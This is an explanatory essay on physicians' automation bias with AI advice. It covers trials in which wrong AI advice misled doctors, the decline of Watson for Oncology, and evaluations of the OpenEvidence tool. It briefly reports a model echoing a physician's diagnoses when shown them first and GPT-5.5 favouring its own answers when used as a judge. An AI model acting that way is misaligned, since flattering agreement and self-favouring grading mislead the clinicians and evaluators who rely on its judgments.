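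By 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson oncology projects, according to MM+M, a trade magazine. Ross and Swetlitz later recounted in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer* that, on the morning STAT published the internal documents, an IBM executive told staff that Watson for Oncology had missed its revenue goals. The executive also discussed plans to add data from real patients and to adjust the software to how different countries treat cancer. About a year later Korea Biomedical Review described the product as "quickly losing popularity" in South Korean hospitals. IBM eventually explored selling the whole Watson Health division, which brought in nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit.

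## Physicians given wrong AI advice: the randomized trials

The Hackensack study of Watson could not separate sensible deference from overreliance. Researchers can do this by taking cases with a known answer, deliberately giving doctors wrong advice on some of them, and counting how often the doctors follow it.

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, and others later documented it among doctors using decision-support software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review's clearest estimate of the size of this bias comes from a 2023 experiment with mammograms.

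### Experience in radiology

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade from a simulated AI product, which the radiologists believed was real and newly developed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

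The AI's correct suggestions on the first ten images gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. It was right on only 70% of the later images, and a system with that accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. Anyone who judged it by its early record would therefore have expected much higher accuracy. But the radiologists could also see the mammograms, and they still followed the AI's suggestions most of the time.

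A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans that show the blood vessels. Each reader looked at 20 scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. In half of the scans, the AI had wrongly marked something as an aneurysm, such as a harmless widening where one artery branches off another.

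| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly, AI right | Mammograms graded correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists read the mammograms almost equally well. A hospital that tested the AI only on cases where its advice was correct would not find out that some of its radiologists were much easier to mislead than others.

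The brain-scan experiment has a better comparison because the same people also read the same scans without the AI. But it had only three readers at each level of experience, so one unusually stubborn expert could account for a good part of the pattern. It's also unclear why the very experienced readers held firm on brain scans but lost 37 points on mammograms. One possible reason is that an expert can check a marked spot on an artery and see that nothing is wrong, while a suggested grade is a judgment about the whole image and gives the reader nothing specific to inspect.

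Experience here means experience with the kind of image in question. The Hackensack "novices" who moved towards Watson's advice were qualified oncologists. A rheumatologist with twenty years of practice who asks about heart failure probably belongs closer to the top row of the table than the bottom.

### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

Language models give their advice in paragraphs, with reasons, which might make a wrong answer harder to resist than a wrong number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with a language model that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran between 20 June and 15 August 2025.

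Forty-four physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan took part in one trial. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about twelve minutes each. For each case, they could consult GPT-4o's recommendation, use conventional references, or do without either.

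The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group could see the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), an essay by a physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes one of the planted errors. The patient, a 55-year-old woman, had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse as the day went on. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells themselves, and cited as evidence an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity,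 that was not in the case notes.

A physician who accepted this answer was showing automation bias in the strict sense, because the evidence against it was in the notes. Rereading them was enough to catch the invented test, even without knowledge of neurology. A doctor who reads an AI's summary of twelve trials is in a weaker position, because the trials aren't on the screen to check it against.

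Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with accurate advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with accurate advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

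Both groups had the same advice on half of the cases, so the loss presumably came from the other half, the three cases with errors. If so, the drop on those three was about twice the average, or 28 points. A similar calculation suggests that the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time on those cases.

### What voluntary use implies

Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. Since the two rates were similar, the planted errors don't seem to have discouraged physicians from consulting it. That is not surprising with only six cases and no feedback, but it means that being free to ignore the AI gave little protection.

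It also means that the 14 points understate how much accuracy fell among physicians who looked at the wrong advice. If 30% of physicians never opened it and got 90.5% of the diagnoses right, like the group with accurate advice, the other 70% must have been right only about half the time for the average to be 62%. This is a rough estimate, because the physicians who chose to look may already have been less sure of the diagnosis.

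The trial's main weakness as a measure of harm is that neither group worked without AI. The 14-point difference comes from comparing wrong advice with right advice, so it combines the harm from the errors with the loss of the help that correct answers would have given. If unaided physicians would have averaged 75% on these cases, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 13 points where it appeared, and right advice raised them by about 10. If they would have averaged 85% without AI, the whole unadjusted 23-point gap between right and wrong advice was harm from the errors.

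Other trials suggest that much of the gap arose because wrong advice lowered physicians' scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, scored American physicians in a similar way and found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning. If correct advice adds little, then losing it can't explain much of the gap. However, the physicians, cases and model were different.

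Jabbour and colleagues did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. In their 2023 study, which Bihorac also describes, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, also includes clinicians who worked without AI. It records whether doctors who saw the AI's advice chose the treatment it mentioned, a neighbouring option or something else. This distinction is useful because a doctor can reject the AI's exact answer and still be swayed towards it.

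### Evidence that physicians can resist

Doctors follow wrong advice in some experiments but not all. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a language model gave a diagnosis with a convincing explanation. When the model was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. People with more clinical experience were better at resisting the wrong advice.

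This fits the radiology results better than it fits the trial in Pakistan, where even trained and qualified physicians did much worse after wrong advice. The most likely explanation is that doctors' resistance to wrong advice depends on how well they could have solved the case alone. A doctor who last saw myasthenia gravis at medical school has a weaker opinion than one who recognises it on sight, and may reasonably suspect that the AI is more likely to be right. Neither result is much evidence of how a doctor with no opinion at all would respond.

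*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians had to spot hallucinations (false statements the model had made up) in medical information from GPT-4o, without being told where the errors were. They caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, declared that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm. Ashoo doubts that doctors can carry that responsibility in the way the Federation assumes, and notes relatively little direct evidence on whether physicians can detect a wrong conclusion when all the citations are accurate. The trials in this section mostly concern a single patient with a known diagnosis, so they are indirect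 evidence about how physicians judge AI claims about a body of research. They probably overstate how well physicians would catch errors in those claims, because an error about a patient is usually easier to find than an error about a hundred papers.

### Training, nudges and going first

The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't show whether AI training affects automation bias, because everyone in it had the training. Ashoo also reads it as showing that training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have lost 25 points rather than the same 14. As Bihorac points out, the trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to eliminate automation bias.

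The team's next trial tested a change to what physicians see when using the model. The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists a start date of January 2026, a planned enrolment of 50 participants and ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models. The nudge had two parts. The first was "baseline accuracy anchoring", which, judging by its name, shows physicians how often the model is right in general. The second was a colour for each case to signal how much confidence the model's recommendation deserved.

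The two components address different parts of calibration. A general accuracy figure can correct a physician's belief that the model is nearly always right, but it is the same for easy and hard cases, so only the colours can show which answers to doubt.

Red and green labels on AI answers can help physicians catch errors only to the extent that they separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the system marks ten answers red, of which five are wrong. A physician who checks every red answer can catch those five errors. The other five errors are marked green, and the physician may be less likely to question them than if they had no label. Watson's green labels had the same problem.

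The registered main question is whether the nudge reduces uncritical acceptance of *incorrect* recommendations. A nudge could do that simply by making physicians suspicious of everything, so it matters just as much whether they also reject more correct advice. If physicians become equally suspicious of all recommendations, they reject one more correct recommendation for every additional incorrect one when half the advice is wrong, as in the first trial's error group, but nine more when the model is right 90% of the time. Some of those rejections won't matter, since the physician may reach the right answer anyway, but a nudge that does well in the first setting could easily do harm in the second.

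The experience that helps radiologists reject false findings may also lead experts to dismiss correct ones. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, says that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the language model alone did better than the physicians who had access to it, so at least some of them must have passed over good answers.

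In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's. The results so far are mixed, according to Bihorac's summary. In an experiment by Everett and colleagues with 70 American physicians, reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable, and giving their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

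In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received the physician's list first, but in only 3% when it did not. Goldman's point about followers applies here, with the AI as the follower. If a doctor shares an opinion and the AI agrees, it may just be repeating that opinion. It is safer for the doctor to write the opinion down and keep it from the AI until it has answered.

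### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Many of the physicians in Pakistan might also have believed a senior colleague who told them the woman had ALS and mentioned an electromyogram. On this view, the trial shows that bad advice harms diagnosis, which nobody doubted, and the term "automation bias" wrongly attributes to automation an effect that bad advice has from any source.

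The trial can't show whether the source of the advice matters, because both groups received advice from the same AI. To test that, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its label.

In an earlier experiment with chest X-rays, human experts wrote all of the advice given to physicians, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Some of the advice was inaccurate. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had written it, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not.

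The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty received the kind of advice a hospital doctor requests from a specialist. They rated the advice as highly when they believed an AI had written it as when they believed a human specialist had, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate.

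Both results support the objection, though the second addresses only half of it. Similar adoption rates show that the label made little difference to what doctors did, but not whether doctors can filter out wrong advice. Testing that requires comparing how often they adopt wrong and correct advice. The X-ray experiment comes closer to doing so because it varied the accuracy of the advice as well as its source.

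If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that a colleague can mislead doctors as easily as an AI can, a course warning doctors about the particular failings of language models would miss much of the problem. It would be better to train them to compare any advice with the case notes. In the myasthenia case, that habit would have helped doctors catch the wrong advice whether it came from an AI or a professor.

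But the objection doesn't make wrong AI advice less of a concern. Doctors who treat AI and specialist advice alike are behaving sensibly only if the two are about equally reliable on the question at hand. Otherwise they are ignoring indirect evidence. Also, ten doctors who ask the same model may well all get the same mistake, while ten who each ask a different colleague will probably get different mistakes and may notice them when they compare notes.

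*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about physicians' failure to filter inaccurate advice, adds that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give each other, but developers can design an AI to communicate uncertainty or teach doctors its limitations before they use it. This seems right, and it applies even if the failure has nothing to do with automation. It assumes, however, that developers know where their system is unreliable.

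### Learning from outcomes

All of these doctors had to decide without finding out whether earlier advice had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop following an AI's recommendations after seeing them fail repeatedly. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through the online platform Prolific.

The physicians had to imagine treating a rare disease, the fictitious "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still in development. An AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

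The AI's labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. Vinas and colleagues take the difference, 50, as the correct rating for both groups. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
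|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, out of 30 | 27 | 17 | 23 | 11 |
| Expected recoveries, out of 30 | 19 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

(The numbers of patients treated follow from the average rates that Vinas and colleagues report, and the expected recoveries follow from those.)

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label, and in both experiments they rated it about 20 points more effective for those patients. Internet users had responded similarly in an earlier version of the study. In the second experiment, the physicians also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

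The first experiment shows how following an AI's advice can produce evidence in its favour. The physicians treated more of the "high" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 19 against 14 in the other group. Anyone who remembered only which group had done better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the physicians had to compare only the treated patients, of whom about 19 in 27 recovered in the "high" group and 12 in 17 in the other. Even then, there were so few patients that a gap of 15 points could easily have appeared or disappeared by chance. The evidence against the labels was therefore weaker than it may sound, and a physician who thought the AI had good data could reasonably have kept some faith in it.

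The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. Patients in the two groups recovered equally often, so the physicians' own decisions could not make the labels look right. The physicians had also left about 19 of the "low" patients untreated, enough to notice that people recovered just as well without the drug.

Part of the explanation may be that the physicians understood "effective" differently from the researchers. Their average ratings for the "high" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who ignored the untreated patients would give about that rating in both experiments. But that physician would also have given about 70 for the "low" group, whose treated patients recovered just as often. The averages there were 51 and 47, so the labels seem to have lowered the ratings.

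After seeing the outcomes, the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", even though its classification was worthless. Here too, reported trust was a poor guide to reliance, since physicians who rated the AI higher did not follow its labels noticeably more than those who rated it lower.

Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to real clinics, where doctors know their patients' histories and can usually do more than give or withhold one drug. The physicians in the study also did not know whether the AI had been tested, and many may have assumed it had. Labeling it "experimental" might well have made them pay more attention to the outcomes.

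Still, the conditions for learning were unusually good in one respect, because the physicians saw 60 outcomes in a single session, each immediately after the decision. A doctor in practice may wait months to learn how a treatment turned out, and rarely learns what would have happened without it. Even so, these experiments suggest that a doctor who uses an AI's advice would struggle to build the kind of track record that Goldman valued. Following the advice determines which outcomes the doctor sees, and the advice also affects how the doctor interprets them.

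Someone other than the user can keep a better record of how an AI tool performs. Bihorac suggests that a hospital buying a diagnostic tool give the same case to a physician and the AI, record each one's impression before sharing it with the other, and examine what happens when they disagree. The hospital should keep tracking the tool's performance once it is in use. This is easier for diagnoses, which a biopsy or a later test will often settle, than for claims about what the research shows.

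## OpenEvidence: physicians asking about fields other than their own

Many American doctors adopted OpenEvidence, their most popular AI tool for research questions, on their own, although hospitals can test diagnostic tools before their doctors rely on them. The free app, introduced in 2024, answers a clinical question with a summary of the research and links to the papers. One night in the summer of 2025, Nicholas Gavin, an emergency doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, saw two medical students and a resident turn to it within seconds when a patient came in with puzzling symptoms. According to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*, Mount Sinai's executives learned from the company that a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors already used the app regularly.

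### How the tool answers and who pays for it

The rheumatologist could type the heart-failure question in ordinary English and add the patient's age and other illnesses. Most such tools search a collection of documents, then pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* points out that the search determines which documents the model sees, so any bias in the search carries over into the reasoning. If the search misses an important trial, the model can accurately summarise everything it received and still give the wrong overall picture.

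*OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review of the product for librarians, lists its content agreements, including those with the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), the JAMA Network, the publisher Wiley, and Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, has said that its model was trained on the full text of NEJM. Martyniuk and McNeil could not tell from the company's announcements whether it was also trained on the full text of the other journals.

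They also used the tool's longer report mode to ask twice, a month apart, for cervical screening guidelines for women aged 18 to 30. The April answer cited 13 references and the May answer cited 23. UpToDate, an older reference work that names its authors, cited 74 on the same topic. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a physician who had carefully checked the April answer would not have checked the one a colleague received in May.

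OpenEvidence is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada because advertisers, many of them drug companies, pay for it. UpToDate costs $579 a year. The company behind OpenEvidence says physicians see advertisements on 5% of their questions, in the few seconds before the answer appears. Goldman advised novices to look at an expert's interests. Anyone can see OpenEvidence's interests, but it is much harder to find out whether they affect its answers, and the two main comparisons of OpenEvidence with other AI models did not test that.

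On 4 December 2026, Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reported that OpenEvidence was offering hospitals free systemwide deployment connected to their electronic health records. The company left the EU in spring 2026, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026).

### What clinicians ask

On 15 October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. It covers roughly 271 million questions that about 952,000 American clinicians, including some 556,000 physicians, asked from January 2024 to June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time. According to Gesund.at, the average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to nearly 40.

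The researchers had a language model sort the questions by purpose and topic. Of the physicians' questions, 33.1% were about treatment and management, 14.1% were about drug information, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*, a post for Swiss doctors, that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions. It is therefore much less clear how reliable the tools are on treatment, which doctors ask about most.

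Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), another essay by Bihorac. Even if the lowest share applied to every specialty, about 60 million of physicians' 172 million questions would have been outside their own field.

Emergency physicians had the highest share of questions outside their specialty, but that figure probably exaggerates the problem. They routinely treat heart attacks and seizures, which a model that sorts questions by disease would presumably file under cardiology and neurology. A question can therefore count as outside a doctor's specialty even when the doctor is competent in the subject. A rheumatologist who asks about heart-failure trials, however, is usually outside both their specialty and their competence.

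Patel and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. Three of them worked for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the company. These ties are less worrying for a count of users and questions than they would be for a finding that the answers were good.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI with three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The general-purpose models did better throughout. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the quarrel that followed.

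The NYU group first used 500 questions from two public test sets and had a panel of three AI models assess the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general-purpose models could have learned the answers during training. The group then added 100 questions based on ones that physicians had asked. Three physicians from a pool of 12 rated each answer without knowing which tool had produced it.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology, citing "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the study. An outsider can't easily judge the accusation about motives. The objection to the public test sets is a good one, but it doesn't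 apply to the 100 added questions. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, two researchers not involved in the study, found those questions the most compelling part of it. But Ghassemi also thought that general-purpose models had an advantage because they write more fluently.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Practising physicians then compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

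| | NYU group | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions | 100, from a workplace version of ChatGPT | 620 in 30 specialties, from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Graders matched to the question's specialty | No known matching | Yes |
| Method | One answer at a time, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| Rated higher | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

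In each study, physicians preferred the kind of tool the questions had come from. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may take different questions to ChatGPT and to OpenEvidence, which could explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because Feng's group also used 187 questions from HealthBench, one of the public test sets the NYU group used, and OpenEvidence still led by a smaller margin. OpenEvidence may also have improved since the NYU group submitted its paper in December 2025.

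Feng and colleagues measured a tool's lead as the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. OpenEvidence led by 25 points on accuracy. Against GPT-5.5, the weakest of the four, graders called OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 15%, so they saw no difference in the remaining 40%. When the researchers counted only answers graders thought "much better", the accuracy lead fell to about 10 points.

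OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the graders. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. But none of the authors worked for the company, and they analysed the ratings without knowing which tool was which, then published the data. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among graders who had an account with it and by 23 points among those who didn't, so loyal users don't account for the result.

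I worry more about how much the graders could check. They typically spent about two minutes on a pair of answers, which is enough time to compare them with what a specialist remembers but not to read the studies. When two graders judged the same pair, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale about 75% of the time, compared with 52% if they had chosen at random. In the main analysis the graders did not see the citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. They must have judged this from the text, perhaps from the guidelines it mentioned.

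Physicians can't learn from either study how often to expect a wrong answer. A tool's rank against three others doesn't show how often it is right. Feng and colleagues also had only about 21 questions per specialty. Even if their specialists had marked each answer right or wrong, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, too wide to distinguish a field where the tool is excellent from one where it is mediocre.

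The tool has also changed since. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company released three new models for clinicians in September 2026, and that its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, the NYU group's other public test set. MedQA uses questions in the style of medical licensing exams, which have agreed answers, whereas a doctor is more likely to need help where the research conflicts.

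### The audit of references

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references the tool returned for 150 prompts. They could not confirm that any was fabricated, and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

This is strong evidence that the papers exist, which is the easiest of the four things a reader has to accept. If one reference in a thousand were fabricated, a sample of this size would typically contain about five. But Lotan and colleagues did not examine whether the papers supported the tool's claims. The answers averaged 33 references each, so a physician who wanted to check the claims against the papers would have far more to read than the rheumatologist with twelve papers. Such an audit also cannot reveal studies that the tool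 missed.

### What a physician outside the field can go on

Many physicians seem to check an answer only when something about it bothers them. One GP told Sermo, a network for doctors, that they use OpenEvidence often but take "an additional step to verify information if I am suspicious". This is a sensible way to save time in one's own field, because a wrong dose or a missing trial looks odd to a specialist. A rheumatologist reading about heart failure would be suspicious much less often, and mostly for reasons that have little to do with cardiology, such as clumsy wording.

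Physicians can also judge an answer by the journals it cites. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, who describes himself as an AI skeptic, told the reporters he was reassured that the answers draw only on high-quality, peer-reviewed research. Publication in a respected journal is some evidence that a study is sound, but not that the tool has summarized it correctly or that it applies to the patient. The editorial accompanying the JAMA study also gives this warning. Journal agreements can introduce bias if the tool favours the journals it has licensed. AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI 'that cannot hallucinate'* quoted an expert's concern about this when the company had deals with only two journal groups.

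In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that rates the quality of the literature behind an answer (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). It uses GRADE, a framework in which reviewers rate how far a body of evidence supports a conclusion. This could be very useful to a non-specialist, who often can't tell a well-tested treatment from a customary one. But reviewers using GRADE must consider, among other things, whether studies are inconsistent and whether unfavourable ones went unpublished, and nobody can judge either properly from only the studies a search retrieved. An AI also assigns the grades, so a physician who uses them to assess an answer has to trust the AI's grading as well.

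Physicians can also look to what their colleagues use. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study chose its tool more often than all other AI chatbots combined. Large hospitals have also endorsed it, including NewYork-Presbyterian, which is making it available at all its sites, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the JAMA study, 90% of users returned from one month to the next, which they would probably not do if they kept finding mistakes.

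Many physicians who use OpenEvidence ask about fields other than their own, where they would miss most of its mistakes. Their loyalty shows that the tool is fast, free and convenient, and that its answers seem right. A cardiologist who finds it accurate on cardiology gives a rheumatologist real evidence, because the cardiologist can recognise a bad answer, but the same cardiologist's enthusiasm about its answers on gout is very weak evidence. It would therefore help to ask colleagues what they use it for and whether they have ever found a mistake in its answers.

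The rheumatologist could also ask another AI to judge the answer. Feng and colleagues tested this by having the three general-purpose models judge their comparisons. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best but ranked the others quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Pooling the three models' votes produced rankings that had almost no correlation with the specialists'.

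### From a known field to an unknown one

The best evidence available to most physicians is probably the tool's record in their own field. Suppose the rheumatologist checks 30 of its answers about rheumatology and finds them all correct. A tool that was right 90% of the time would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time, so its accuracy on such questions is probably above 90%. This is better evidence than some published studies offer. The newspaper report mentions a Mayo Clinic study in which the tool did well, but *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* notes that the study covered five cases. A tool that is wrong on one question in four would still get all five right about a quarter of the time.

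How useful the 30 answers are for judging the tool on heart failure depends on how closely its accuracy in rheumatology tracks its accuracy in cardiology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool is right 95% of the time in half of all medical fields and 75% of the time in the other half, and that rheumatology is known to be in the more accurate half. If accuracy in the two fields is unrelated, the rheumatologist should still expect 85% in cardiology, the average over all fields. If the two fields are always in the same half, the rheumatologist should expect 95%. If there is an 80% chance that they are in the same half, the figure is 91%.

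Some causes of error are common to every field, because the same software does the searching and the writing. Lotan and colleagues, for example, found no confirmed fabrications in any of five specialties, so a physician who never sees an invented reference in one field can reasonably expect not to see one in another. But they also found that the tool drew on a narrower range of journals in some specialties than in others, which a physician can't learn from its record in one field.

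The quality of medical evidence also differs from field to field. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* analysed more than 13,000 GRADE ratings from Cochrane reviews and found that 54% of the evidence was of low or very low quality. In most fields less than half was of high or moderate quality, and in some, such as dentistry, less than a quarter. Weak evidence may make AI answers less reliable. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence was among the best, but all or most of the tools got some of the same questions wrong, often where evidence was limited or the guideline's advice was subtle. For example, when asked about risk factors for infection after a fracture, most chose familiar conditions such as diabetes instead of smoking, which the guideline named based on weak evidence.

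The right papers may also be harder to find in some fields. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* found that UpToDate eventually cited about one in 43 published papers in rheumatology, but only one in 153 in geriatrics. This is a rough measure, since research on older patients also appears in other journals. Still, a search that works well in rheumatology might do worse on a question about people over eighty. Sensible Medicine adds that tools like these probably lag wherever the evidence is changing, for instance on newly approved treatments.

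Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026), in *Promise or Precaution*, tested whether the tool adapts its answers to different places. In summer 2025, eleven clinicians in six countries gave it standard cases of common conditions, each stating the clinician's hospital and country. They rated the answers within their own specialties and judged 88% completely or almost entirely accurate. But the references were overwhelmingly American, and the tool did not list malaria as a possible cause of a child's fever in Kenya.

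An American paediatrician could have checked dozens of answers about feverish children, found them excellent, and still had no warning of this omission. A doctor in Kenya would notice it at once. The study was small and its authors rated the answers themselves, but the malaria case is enough to show that an answer can be dangerous even when everything it states is accurate.

OpenEvidence's record in a physician's own field may understate its accuracy in other fields. Specialists tend to ask hard questions about their own subject because they already know the easy answers. Outside it, they ask more basic questions, which clear guidelines often cover. A rheumatologist who asks which drugs to start in ordinary heart failure may well get a more reliable answer than a cardiologist who asks about a rare form of it. This probably holds for many everyday questions, but it is less reassuring when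 the patient is unusual, as an 85-year-old with two serious diseases often is, because the non-specialist may not realise that the basic answer no longer applies.

A physician's general impression of the tool is a much worse guide than deliberate checks. Suppose the tool answers 85 of 100 questions correctly in the physician's field and 85 of 100 outside it. The physician notices all 15 mistakes in their own field but only two or three of the 15 outside it, which is about the rate at which the junior clinicians in Ashoo's account caught false statements. The tool will then seem to be right 85% of the time in the familiar field and about 98% in the unfamiliar one. A physician who relied on memory alone could end up trusting the tool more outside their field, where they are less able to judge it.

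A hospital with many specialties could do better by having each department grade answers in its own field and share the results. A rheumatologist would then know how cardiologists rated the tool on heart failure, and the hospital would learn how well accuracy in one field predicts accuracy in another. The hospital would need many more than 21 questions per field.

### What doctors would do without it

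The rheumatologist may still be right to use the tool, because with the patient waiting, the alternative may be a lecture remembered from medical school. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* quotes Joel Gordon, a family physician, who compares the length of a patient's chart to *Moby Dick* and notes that emergency doctors have minutes to get through it. The number of treatments also keeps growing. A rural practice may have no specialist to ask, and doctors in smaller practices told the reporters that the technology had won them over.

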